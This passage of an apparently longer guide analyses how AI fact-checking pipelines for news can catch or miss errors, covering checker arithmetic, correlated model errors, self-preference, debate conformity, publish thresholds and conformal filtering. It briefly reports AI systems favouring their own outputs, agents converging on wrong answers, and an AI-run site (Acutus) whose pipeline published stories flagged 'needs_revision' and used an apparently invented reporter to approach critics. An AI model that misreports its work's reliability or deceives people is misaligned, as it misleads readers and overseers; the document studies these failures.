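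An agent can check some claims in a breaking story immediately. It can confirm a mayor's name, party and election date from older records. It can also look for evidence that would exist if the claim were true, such as a court record of a company's bankruptcy filing or readings of a large earthquake from several countries' seismic networks. If the evidence should exist by now and doesn't, the agent has a reason to doubt the claim, though official websites can be slow to update.

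An agent may have nowhere to check claims about private meetings, motives or casualties at a remote site. It can then only abstain and report who made the claim. A model that has to choose between true and false will guess, so the software must offer "not enough evidence" as an answer and pass that answer on unchanged to the step that decides whether to publish.

### What a flag is worth

The imaginary gate caught 80% of false claims and wrongly flagged 10% of true ones. Only 30% of its flags were correct, because just 50 of the 1,000 claims it examined were false. On a benchmark where half the claims are false, 89% of the same gate's flags would be correct, even though it would be no better at telling true claims from false ones.

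| False claims per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | True claims flagged | Share of flags that are right | Chance that a 20-claim article still contains an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% | 4% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% | 21% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80 | 67% | 66% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 89% | 98% |

The last column assumes that the software deletes every flagged claim. With 50 false claims per 1,000, 865 claims remain and 10 of them are false, or 1.2%. The chance that an article of 20 such claims contains at least one false one is:

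1 − (855 ÷ 865)^20 ≈ 0.21

Without the gate, the chance of an article containing an error would be 64%, so the gate is well worth having. Even with the gate, one article in five would contain an error.

The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently. In practice they cluster, because one bad source can put several false claims into the same article. Fewer articles would then contain errors, but each of those would contain more. Errors from one source may also be alike, so a checker that misses one could easily miss the others.

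Deleting every flagged claim would remove about two true claims from an average article of 20. Blocking every article with a flag would be worse, because an article with 20 true claims and no errors would have an 88% chance of being blocked by at least one false alarm. A flagged claim should therefore be checked more closely, by a person, a better search or a second model, before anything is deleted.

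A publisher improving its checker has to decide whether it is more urgent to catch more false claims or to raise fewer false alarms. Raising the share of false claims caught from 80% to 90% would reduce the chance of an error in a 20-claim article from 21% to 11%, but only 32% of flagged claims would be false. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% would raise that share to 68%, but would reduce the chance of an error only from 21% to 19%. If people review the flags, cutting false alarms may prevent more errors than calculated here, because reviewers who see mostly false alarms stop paying attention.

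### *Der Spiegel*'s checking tool

Der Spiegel publishes too many articles a day for its fact-checkers to read them all, so its fact-checking department built a tool to do the first round of checking. The Online News Association's *Case Study* describes it as a beta version, apparently in late 2024, and gives no figures for its accuracy. A fact-checker pastes in an article, and a language model extracts names, dates, places and other factual statements. Agents check these against the model's own knowledge and web searches. The tool then gives each statement a confidence score and flags low-scoring ones for a person to investigate.

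This is a sensible use of an imperfect checker, because a false alarm takes some of a fact-checker's time but removes nothing from the article. At the rates in the example, an article of 20 claims would produce about three flags, roughly one of them correct.

Relying on the model's own knowledge is riskier, for the same reasons as with any recent event. Der Spiegel planned to add searches of its own press database, which should help with people and events the magazine has covered before.

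The confidence scores also need testing. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) found that the confidence models state is usually too high. For GPT-4o mini on one set of difficult claims, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 39 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues instead calculate confidence from two measurements. One is how much more likely the model is to output the word "true" than "false". For the other, they have the model explain the claim once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and measure how much the explanations contradict each other. This reduced the gap for GPT-4o mini to 21 points, which is still large.

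The system lets a model answer without searching when it is both certain and consistent. That saves money on settled facts, but a news pipeline shouldn't copy it, because a model can be certain and consistent about who the mayor is even if the mayor changed yesterday.

The statements the tool does not flag are the larger risk, because a busy fact-checker will have little reason to read them. Der Spiegel could check a random sample of them by hand, extending the spot checks its commission proposed after the Relotius case. If six of 500 sampled statements were false, the newsroom would know that about 1.2% of what passes the tool is wrong. Without such checks, it would see the tool's false alarms every day but learn about the errors the tool missed only when readers complained.

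## Using one model to check another

A publisher that can't pay people to check every claim will probably have a second model do some of the checking. How much this helps depends on what information the second model has and how often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

### What the reviewer can see

Suppose the battery maker's press release states that its cell keeps 90% of its capacity after 2,000 charges, but the draft gives 95%. A reviewer agent that receives only the draft would notice if one paragraph gave 95% and another 90%. But if the draft uses 95% throughout, the reviewer has no more reason to object than the one that approved the wrong Boeing figure, so its approval shows only that the draft is consistent and plausible.

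A reviewer that also receives the press release can find the mistake, but it will then accept the company's figure of 90%, even if the company exaggerated. To discover the exaggeration, the reviewer needs to run its own search, which might turn up a laboratory test that measured 84%. Giving it the writer's search results would not be enough, because they would leave out anything the writer's search missed.

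A model from another company may read the release more carefully or have learned different facts in training, but it still can't compare the draft with a document it doesn't have.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of false claims. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of false claims (0.20 × 0.20) will get past both. If the second checker misses 60% of what the first missed, 12% (0.20 × 0.60) will. Testing the second checker alone would not reveal this overlap, because it still misses only 20% of all false claims.

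Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the same relationship as a formula:

joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two escape rates, and ρ is the correlation between the checkers' misses. ρ is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if two equally good checkers always miss the same claims. When both escape rates are 20%, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so a joint miss rate of 12% means ρ is 0.5.

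Improving each checker can help more than making the two checkers more different. If each misses 20% of errors and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both will miss 12% of errors. Lowering the correlation to 0.4 would reduce that to 10.4%, while keeping it at 0.5 and lowering each checker's miss rate to 15% would reduce it to 8.6%.

Adding a second checker also increases false alarms if the pipeline acts on a flag from either one. The table uses the same 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, with a false alarm rate of 10% for each checker. It assumes that false alarms are as strongly correlated as misses.

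| | One checker | Two, independent | Two, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims missed | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| True claims flagged | 95 | 180 | 138 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 21% | 24% |

With correlated checkers, the publisher catches four more false claims and has to deal with 43 more false alarms.

### How much models' mistakes overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this overlap. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company. It was also greater between more accurate models, so it may not shrink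 as models improve.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they can't go into the formula. But they matter for a reviewer that works out its own answer and compares it with the draft, because it will approve an error that it also makes. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges in this way, each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

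Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a task much closer to checking citations. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

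9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the other 9% may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation only slightly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured the correlation for 15 models current in June 2026. Gorbett and colleagues measured it for 15 open-weight models. The last column gives the formula's result for two checkers that each miss 20% of false claims.

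| Test | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families | Joint misses, within and across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 12.4% and 11.3% |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 10.4% and 10.1% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% and 8.2% |

Gorbett and colleagues also measured the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted, which was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a second method of reading the models' judgments, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. Both methods rely on the models' internal activity, which a publisher using a commercial model can't see.

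Asking a different model is still a much better check than asking the same model again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found that errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, asked GPT-4.1 hard science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

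People's mistakes seem to overlap less than models' mistakes do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The difference suggests that one human reader may add more to a check than several extra models, though these figures are for forecasting rather than fact-checking.

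### Do models favor their own text?

A model reviewing its own draft might also prefer it because the draft is its own. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarizes a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, in which leading models could recognize their own outputs and favored them. The better a model was at recognizing its outputs, the stronger the bias.

A simpler explanation for much of this is that a model that gets a question wrong is also likely to judge answers to it badly, whoever wrote them. To separate this effect from self-preference, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues had models compare their own wrong answers with better ones (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026). They then replaced each wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the judges often preferred that wrong answer too. On average, poor judgment on hard questions accounted for 89.6%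 of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

Some bias remained. On one set of open-ended questions, Google's Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers a 43.5% probability of being the better of two, 22.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. A fact-checking agent, however, usually judges one claim at a time rather than choosing between two answers.

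*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found that all three models tested were much more likely to adopt another agent's answer when it was labeled as their own earlier answer. Moving the answer to a different position had almost no effect. A pipeline should therefore give the draft to the reviewer in a new conversation, without telling the reviewer that it wrote the text. Repeated self-editing is also risky, since earlier work cited in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that self-preference grows when a model refines its own output.

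### Letting the agents debate

Some systems have several agents discuss a claim before they vote. Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, built one for checking long texts:

1. A clerk agent splits the text into claims and drops anything that nobody could check.
2. Three evaluators with different roles, such as critic or news author, speak in turn. Each can read what the others have said and decide whether to search the web.
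3. In a second round they respond to one another and may change their verdicts.
4. A judge agent adopts the majority verdict.

With GPT-4o mini in all three evaluator roles, the system had the best F1 score in six of ten comparisons with two rivals that used a single checker, and tied for best in two more. On claims from the BingCheck collection, it missed 24% of the false ones and wrongly flagged 14% of the true ones. FIRE, the stronger rival there, missed 33% and wrongly flagged 9%. The test included only 42 false claims, so the debate system caught about four more than FIRE.

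Web search contributed more than debate. Removing search lowered the F1 score for false claims on BingCheck from 0.73 to 0.57, while removing the second round lowered it to 0.64 and removing the roles lowered it only to 0.72. Using models from three companies lowered the score slightly on all four collections tested, because the agents misled each other more often.

The second round gives each agent both more time to think and a chance to hear the others, and Ning and colleagues did not separate these effects. Batra and colleagues did. For each of three small models, they compared debates among three copies with a control in which the copies reconsidered their answers alone. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a simple vote on the first answers for two of the models, with no clear gain for the third. But the share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong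 answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after debate than in the control.

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, found that disagreement disappeared even faster. Seven models from different providers judged whether pieces of code were correct, first separately and then after seeing each other's verdicts and reasons. On 291 pieces, unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Before the debate, at least one judge had dissented from about two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions, but by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous.

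When the judges looked again without seeing any other verdicts, unanimity rose by about 80% as much as when they saw them, so most of the increase was not due to persuasion. The 291 pieces were also easier than average, because Shu had to drop any piece on which a judge's reply was unreadable, and the dropped pieces were often disputed.

Debate can also correct errors. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports that when at least one agent had the right answer, other agents switched to a right answer more often than to a wrong one, although the group's final answer didn't necessarily improve. The case for debate is stronger when agents bring different evidence. In Jeong, Choi and colleagues' *Tool-MAD* (2026), one agent searches a store of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web, and both can search again after reading the other's argument. Tool-MAD was up to 5.5% more accurate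 than a debate system whose evidence stayed fixed.

Voting without debate keeps disagreement visible but often fails to beat the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

A publisher can also use a panel's vote to find doubtful claims. In the first round of Shu's full test of 600 pieces of code, the panel was right on 65.3% of the pieces where it split four to three and on 85.5% of the rest. A close vote is therefore a good reason to send a claim to a person. The software should record the votes before any agent sees another's verdict.

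### Making a reviewer more independent

Code should replace the second model wherever the comparison is simple enough. In the experiment with company filings, GPT-4o missed 28% of the errors planted in the first agent's text, and the number-matching program missed 8.1%. If their misses were independent, about 2.3% of the errors would have gotten past both, which matches the result. This is only weak evidence of independence, because GPT-4o's false alarm rate is unknown and random flags would also look independent.

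When code can't check a claim, the best-supported change is to give the reviewer separate evidence. Search had the largest effect in *MAD-Fact*, and *Tool-MAD* did well with two different sources. The reviewer should write its own search queries and, if possible, use a different search service. It still has to trace what it finds to the original source.

Indirect evidence supports hiding the writer's reasoning from the reviewer. Batra and colleagues separated each message from another agent into its answer and its reasoning, and found that the reasoning accounted for 69% of the influence on one model and 60% on another. *SLMJury* (2026) describes one set of debates among small models in which incorrect arguments swayed the correct agent in 35% to 40% of the cases where the agents initially disagreed. A reviewer should therefore get the claim, the source passages and any code behind a calculation,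 but not the writer's explanation of why the claim is true. These studies did not test this on news articles.

The wording of the reviewer's instructions, such as a request to refute the claim, may make little difference. Removing the roles in *MAD-Fact*, including the critic, hardly changed its scores. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that promising agents a reward for correct answers did not significantly reduce how often they switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

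Changing the question seems more promising. The software can ask in one conversation whether the cell keeps at least 90% of its capacity and in another whether it keeps less than 90%. A model that answers yes to both has made a mistake, and the software can detect this without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of opposite claims, correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. Such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared, depending on the dataset. The method can't catch a model whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

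Choosing a checker from another model family comes last because the measured benefit is small. It is still worth doing if the second model is as accurate as the alternatives. That may be true for Redazione Zero, which pairs an Anthropic model with an OpenAI one. A weaker model chosen only for variety could let more errors through, but a stronger one can help a lot. In most of the pairings in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second, usually stronger model was better at detecting the first model's errors than the first model's own confidence was.

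A publisher can measure how independent its second checker is from the first by planting errors in old stories and counting how many of the first checker's misses the second one catches. The test needs many planted errors because only the ones the first checker misses can be used to test the second. If the first checker misses 20% of 200 planted errors, only 40 remain. If the second then misses 24 of those 40, its true miss rate on such errors could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

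## Deciding whether to publish, hold or drop a story

A second checker that finds an error protects readers only if the publisher changes or stops the article. The final check in Singh and Pawar's experiment could not change or stop an article, and it made almost no difference. A warning can still help if somebody acts on it, as is supposed to happen with Der Spiegel's checking tool. But in two recent cases, publishers got clear warnings from their own tests and published anyway.

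### Forty-two stories marked "needs_revision"

The Wire by Acutus, an anonymous US news site, published 94 articles within four months of its launch on December 29, 2025. Anyone with a browser could download its database, which held the finished stories and an internal record of how the site produced each one. Johnston (2026) analyzed the record in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, an article for Model Republic, a publication run by a group that investigates AI companies.

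An AI reviewer apparently checked each story in five ways. It gave scores out of 100 for style, accuracy of quotations, verification of sources and something labeled only "acutus", and it gave fact-checking a status instead. It also listed problems and proposed corrections in every category except "acutus", and the software logged when each problem was marked as resolved.

The median time between the first resolved problem and the last was 44 seconds. The click to publish came a median of 10 seconds later. The reviewer's overall verdict was "needs_revision" on 42 of the 94 stories (45%), and Acutus published all 42.

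Those numbers come from the site's own data, but part of the explanation is inference. Johnston calls his account of how the site works a "best guess" based on its code, and he presumes that a user resolved the problems. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes the pipeline as "fully automated". If a person clicked the button, that description is wrong, and someone could have stopped each of these stories.

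The review may have been more careful than the timestamps suggest. They start when someone resolves the first problem, so they leave out any time spent reading the draft before that. For some problems, the record keeps the AI's original wording next to a suggested edit, so the review may have improved a few sentences. And if the software never updated its overall verdict after the corrections, some of the 42 stories were better than the label suggests. Johnston did not count the false claims in the stories. But the record does show that a story could be published despite the label.

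One line of code that disabled the publish button while the verdict was "needs_revision" could have changed that. An editor who disagreed with the verdict could override it by typing a reason, and the software would store the reason with the editor's name. A publisher that found 42 overrides in 94 stories would know that either the reviewer was bad or the editor was ignoring a good one, and could find out which by checking a few of the 42 by hand.

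Acutus had published nothing more by August 2026 and had attracted almost no readers, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*. Johnston's investigation began with an interview request from "Michael Chen", an Acutus reporter who seems not to exist. Chen also emailed PauseAI, a campaign group that Acutus has criticized, in February, according to the group's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

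Nobody has proved who paid for the site. Johnston traced a connection through a public relations firm to Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* calls the connection "not a smoking gun", and both OpenAI and the fund have distanced themselves from Acutus. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the fund's spokesman also denied that the fund had ever received money from OpenAI.

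### A test that most scripts failed

In December 2025, The Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast", which uses AI to turn the newspaper's reporting into a separate audio briefing for each listener. It went ahead even though testers had rated most of the sample scripts unpublishable. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, quotes from the internal review of those tests, in which between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed across three rounds.

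The testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt, so some of the failures may have been minor. But the review concluded that further small changes to the AI's instructions were unlikely to help much. The product review team recommended releasing the podcast anyway. It promised to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom and to label the podcast a work in progress that could contain errors.

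Less than 48 hours after the Washington Post launched its AI-generated podcast, staff had found scripts with invented quotations, real quotations credited to the wrong person, or a source's opinion presented as the newspaper's position. *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) cites four people at the Post for this account. The newspaper replied that products are normally developed this way and that the podcast was still a beta, or trial version. It planned to continue, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*.

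That defense is less reasonable for invented quotations than it would be for a new playlist button. An invented quotation can harm the person quoted, who never agreed to take part in a trial, and a general warning doesn't tell listeners which sentence to distrust. Editors can't realistically check a different script for every listener, so the test before the launch was the best chance to stop these errors.

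The Post could have made the test binding by setting a pass mark beforehand, such as requiring 95% of scripts to be publishable. To launch with a lower score, the product team would then have had to lower the standard openly. Giving the newsroom a veto would also have helped, and nothing in Tani's reports suggests it had one.

### Rules that do block

After Ars Technica published the invented Shambaugh quotations, its editor wrote that the site's rule on AI-generated material "is not optional", as 404 Media reported. But hurried reporters can skip a rule if nothing stops them from publishing without following it. Two small AI-run sites have put some of their rules into code instead.

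RunAgentRun is an agent-run news site that covers AI for small businesses. An expensive model built the site and supervises it, while a cheaper one researches and writes articles three times a day. *How We Built an Agent-Run News Site in 24 Hours* (RunAgentRun, 2026) describes a validator that "blocks unsourced claims". A person who spends minutes a day on the site approves anything an agent is unsure about. If an update fails, the system restores the previous version of the site.

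If the validator accepts any working link as a source, it will pass the most common kind of faulty citation, a real page that doesn't support the claim. Restoring the previous version protects the site from technical failures, but a false article that loads properly will stay up. Human approval works only if the agent detects its own uncertainty, which it may fail to do because models tend to be overconfident.

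The other site is Skeptik, built by the developer Harish Kotra. One agent drafts each story, a "skeptic" agent looks for bias and weak reasoning, and a third checks the claims. Ordinary code then applies two rules, which Kotra reproduces in *Building Skeptik*. The code rejects the story if the number of false claims is over a set limit. If the skeptic's score is too high, it returns the draft to the writing agent with the objections.

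Kotra doesn't give the limits, and they are hard to choose. A limit of one would let through a story containing a claim that the checker had just judged false, even if the claim accused someone of a crime. A limit of zero would reject far too many stories, since false alarms alone could block most accurate ones. A better rule than counting flagged claims would be to hold a story with any flagged claim until a closer check confirms the claim or an agent corrects or removes it.

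In the first version of Skeptik, if an outside service such as the search engine failed, the software could quietly substitute synthetic or prepared content. This kept demonstrations running, but a live site could have published fabrications whenever the real sources were unavailable. The current version reports the failure on the home page instead, which engineers call failing closed. A pipeline should apply the same principle and hold a story when a fact-checking agent times out.

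The people who built the systems wrote both descriptions, and neither includes a count of the false claims the rules stopped or missed. The descriptions are good evidence that a blocking rule is easy to build, but they show almost nothing about how well these two rules work.

### The cost of an error and the cost of a delay

A gate that can block needs a threshold, the level of doubt at which it does so. The right level depends on how much harm a false claim would do and how much readers would lose if the publisher held back a true one. Let p be the probability that a claim is false after all the checks, E the harm of publishing it if it is false, and D the loss from holding it if it is true. Publishing is the better choice if:

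p × E < (1 − p) × D

This is the same as p < D ÷ (D + E). If an error does four times as much harm as a delay, the publisher should accept up to a one-in-five chance of error. Nobody can measure E and D exactly, and the ratios in this table are invented, but to choose even a rough ratio, a publisher has to decide how the harm of an error compares with the harm of a delay.

| Claim | Harm of an error compared with a delay | Publish if the chance of error is below | Evidence to require |
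|---|---|---|---|
| A library's new opening hours | 4 times | 20% | The library's own notice, with a current date |
| A company's quarterly profit | 49 times | 2% | An exact match with the company's filing |
| Fraud by a named person | 999 times | 0.1% | A court record or two independent sources, a request for a response, and a person who reads the text |

Of the claims that pass the imaginary gate from earlier sections, 1.2% are false. That rate is low enough for the profit figure but 12 times the limit for the accusation. Adding a second checker whose mistakes are completely independent would reduce the rate to about 0.26%, which is still too high. Automatic checking at these error rates therefore can't by itself justify publishing an accusation.

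Waiting can lower p, but only if new evidence is likely to arrive. A 40-minute wait was enough to check a post about the mayor's resignation, because a city publishes resignation letters. A rumor about a private conversation may be no easier to verify after a month. Every held story therefore needs a deadline and a list of the evidence that would allow publication. Otherwise it will become too old to publish without anyone having decided to drop it.

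Holding stories also creates work. At the gate's error rates, a 20-claim article has about 2.7 flagged claims. A site that publishes 21 articles a day, as RuntimeWire did at first, would have to resolve about 57 flags a day, which would take nearly five hours at five minutes each. If the publisher has only one hour a day for this, the person resolving the flags will soon be rushing through them, as whoever ran Acutus did. Such a publisher should publish fewer stories or choose kinds that produce fewer flags.

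A publisher that considers only its own interests will set its thresholds too loosely, because it keeps the rewards of speed while other people suffer most of the harm from its errors. Salkever, for example, bookmarked RuntimeWire and signed up for its daily text messages after it beat WIRED to the Black Hat story. When the false United Airlines report spread in 2008, shareholders who sold at the bottom took the losses.

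Sorting stories by legal risk, as RuntimeWire does, only partly corrects this, because a wrong deadline for registering to vote can keep readers from voting without defaming anybody. Conversely, an article about a fraud conviction, taken directly from the court's judgment, is almost certainly correct but may still bring a threatening letter from a lawyer. The software should therefore give separate ratings for the chance of error, the harm to readers and the people named, and the legal risk. It should send a story to a person if the harm rating is high, even when the legal risk is low.

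A story that makes an accusation also should not treat a person's failure to reply as a fault. Acutus ran an article attacking John Sherman, a campaigner on AI safety, for suggesting on his podcast that people would burn down data centers if they understood the risks of AI. According to Johnston, the article named a former lieutenant governor who advises Sherman's nonprofit. It reported that she had not answered requests for comment and "did not denounce the calls for violence", which presents her silence as a fault.

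If the requests came from the same imaginary reporter who wrote to other people, she had good reason to ignore them. A gate can find and hold sentences that combine a failure to reply with a judgment about the person. The publisher may report that she did not reply if it can show that it contacted her at a genuine address and gave her reasonable time to respond.

### A filter with a statistical guarantee

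The threshold formula requires a probability, but a checker usually produces a score, and a score of 90 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of being true. Conformal factuality is a way to choose a cutoff without relying on the score's literal meaning. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed it from conformal prediction, a statistical method for limiting how often any model's output is wrong. The publisher chooses what share of articles should contain no false claims, and the method works out how many doubtful claims to remove:

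1. People take a set of old drafts, called the calibration set, and mark every claim as true or false.
2. The checker scores each claim, with higher scores for claims it considers more likely to be true.
3. For each draft, the software notes the highest score that a false claim received. Removing every claim up to that score would have left only true ones.
4. The software sorts these scores and picks one as the cutoff. With n drafts and a target of 80%, it takes the one at position (n + 1) × 0.8, rounded up.
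5. In each new draft, it removes every claim that scores no higher than the cutoff.

Suppose a publisher has nine old drafts, and the highest-scoring false claim in each scored 12, 25, 31, 40, 48, 55, 63, 71 and 88. For a target of 80%, the cutoff is the eighth-lowest score, 71, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. A new draft whose four claims score 96, 84, 70 and 52 would lose the last two, even if both were true.

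The method works because, if a new draft resembles the old ones, its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to fall in any of the ten ranges between the old drafts' scores (below 12, 12 to 25, and so on up to above 88). In eight of the ten, the claim scores below 71, so the filter removes every false claim.

The guarantee applies to whole articles. With a target of 80%, on average at least four in five articles will contain no false claims, but the others may each contain several, so the target doesn't limit the share of claims that are false. It also doesn't guarantee that any particular article is free of false claims.

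Higher targets require more drafts. Nine drafts can support a target of at most 90%, and a 99% target requires at least 99. With exactly 99 drafts, the worst one sets the cutoff for everything the site publishes.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three collections and marked the claims by hand. To score a claim, they had GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counted how often the claim reappeared. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims at first. The filter raised that to about 80% but removed roughly half of the claims. For example, it cut the date of birth and some award nominations from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy but kept his newspaper career.

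GPT-4 wrote those biographies from memory. A news pipeline that works from sources should start with fewer false claims, so the filter should remove less text. But a model then has to join the remaining claims into readable prose, and the guarantee holds only if it adds no new claims. The pipeline therefore still has to check the final text against its sources.

### When the guarantee fails

The main assumption is that a new draft could be swapped with any draft in the calibration set without changing the statistics. This often fails in news, where a publisher may switch to another model or start covering a war, or someone may begin planting false pages on a subject the site follows.

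In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models answer from reference texts, then used a cutoff to filter the claims in the answers. When they set the cutoff using GPT-4's claims and applied it to a different model's claims, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. In another test, they replaced between a tenth and half of the true claims with plausible false ones. The more they replaced, the further the results fell below the target.

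Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee, but it made the filter so strict that many more answers were left empty. The usual measure counts an empty answer as fully factual because it contains no false claims. A publisher could therefore meet its target even if the filter removed all the text from every article, so it should always report how much text the filter keeps along with the share of articles that are free of errors.

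Recalibrating also takes a lot of work. Marking 100 drafts of 20 claims each, at three minutes per claim, would take 100 hours, and the publisher would have to repeat the marking after any major change to the pipeline. Scoring can take little compute, though. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained only to judge whether a text supports a claim did as well as much larger language models. But such a scorer can't catch inherited errors.

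A site can also meet its overall accuracy target while doing poorly on the stories that matter most. Suppose it wants 80% of its stories to be free of errors, and it publishes 900 routine notices and 100 accusations. If 765 notices and 35 accusations are free of errors, the site meets its target exactly, although 65 accusations contain a false claim.

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) found that the filter can be less trustworthy on some topics than others and that it removes many true claims. Part of its solution is to issue a weaker guarantee when a strict one would remove too much of the text. That may suit a chatbot, whose user can see the lower number and decide what to do. A news site should hold an accusation that can't meet the normal standard, because readers won't take a printed guarantee of 60% as a reason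 to doubt it.

Calibrating each type of story separately suits a newsroom better. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) presents a version of the method whose guarantee holds within each group as well as overall. But the publisher then needs a separate calibration set for accusations, and a small site may not have published enough accusations to build one. For now, conformal filtering seems most useful for routine stories that a site produces in large numbers from the same few sources.

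### One story, claim by claim

At 9:00 an anonymous user on X posts that a battery maker is about to recall 20,000 home batteries after one set a house on fire. The user claims to be a former engineer at the company and alleges that its chief executive has known about the fault since March. An agent drafts a story headlined "Battery maker hid fire risk".

| Claim | 9:00 | 9:25 | 5 p.m. the next day |
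|---|---|---|---|
| The company is recalling a home battery | Hold | Publish | |
| The recall covers 20,000 batteries | Hold | Correct to 12,000 and publish | |
| A battery set a house on fire | Hold | Cut | |
| The chief executive knew in March | Hold | Hold | Drop |

At 9:00 the gate holds the whole story, because everything in it comes from one anonymous post. The software starts checking the product safety regulator's website every minute, since a real recall would have to appear there.

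The regulator publishes a recall notice at 9:25. It covers 12,000 batteries and mentions overheating but no fire. Delay could now put readers at risk, because some may have one of these batteries at home. The gate approves the recall claim, changes the number of batteries to 12,000 and removes the claim about a fire. If the fire department later confirms a fire, an agent can add it.

Cutting a claim can change the meaning of what remains. In the draft, the sentence after the accusation was "The company has not responded to this." With the accusation gone, "this" would refer to the recall, which the company has announced. The headline also repeats the accusation in the word "hid". So the software runs the final comparison again on the shortened draft, and it flags both the sentence and the headline. A rewritten version, headlined "Battery maker recalls 12,000 home batteries", goes out at 9:28.

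The accusation goes to a named editor. She asks the account's owner for documents and proof that they worked at the company, and asks the chief executive to respond by 5 p.m. the next day. The company denies the allegation. The account's owner sends a cropped screenshot of an email with no sender or date, then stops replying. By then three other sites have repeated the allegation, but all three cite the same post.

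The editor drops the story. She records that the evidence was insufficient, not that the claim is false, and the software attaches her note to the post and to the three articles that copied it. An agent that later finds any of these will see the note before it starts another draft. If a prosecutor later charges the chief executive, the editor can reopen the story with the original post, the screenshot and the company's denial already on file.

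## Finding and correcting errors after publication

Some false claims will pass every check before publication, and someone then has to notice them. Merket told WIRED in August 2026 that he issues corrections when RuntimeWire gets facts wrong, and that he had issued three so far. The site had published nearly 2,000 stories by then. So few corrections could mean that its agents are far more accurate than human reporters, or that almost nobody reports the agents' mistakes.

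### What a count of corrections measures

A correction appears only if someone notices the error and the publisher hears about it and agrees to act. In a follow-up to his accuracy survey, Maier tracked 1,220 newspaper stories that sources had identified as factually wrong. He writes in Nieman Reports that the papers corrected 23 of them, or 1.9%. Slate calculated in 2007 that, at that rate, the average newspaper would need to give corrections 50 times as much space to correct every such error.

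The papers never learned of most of the errors, because only about one source in ten reported the mistakes they found. Sources considered many of the errors too small to report. Some also thought a correction would achieve little or feared reprisals if they complained.

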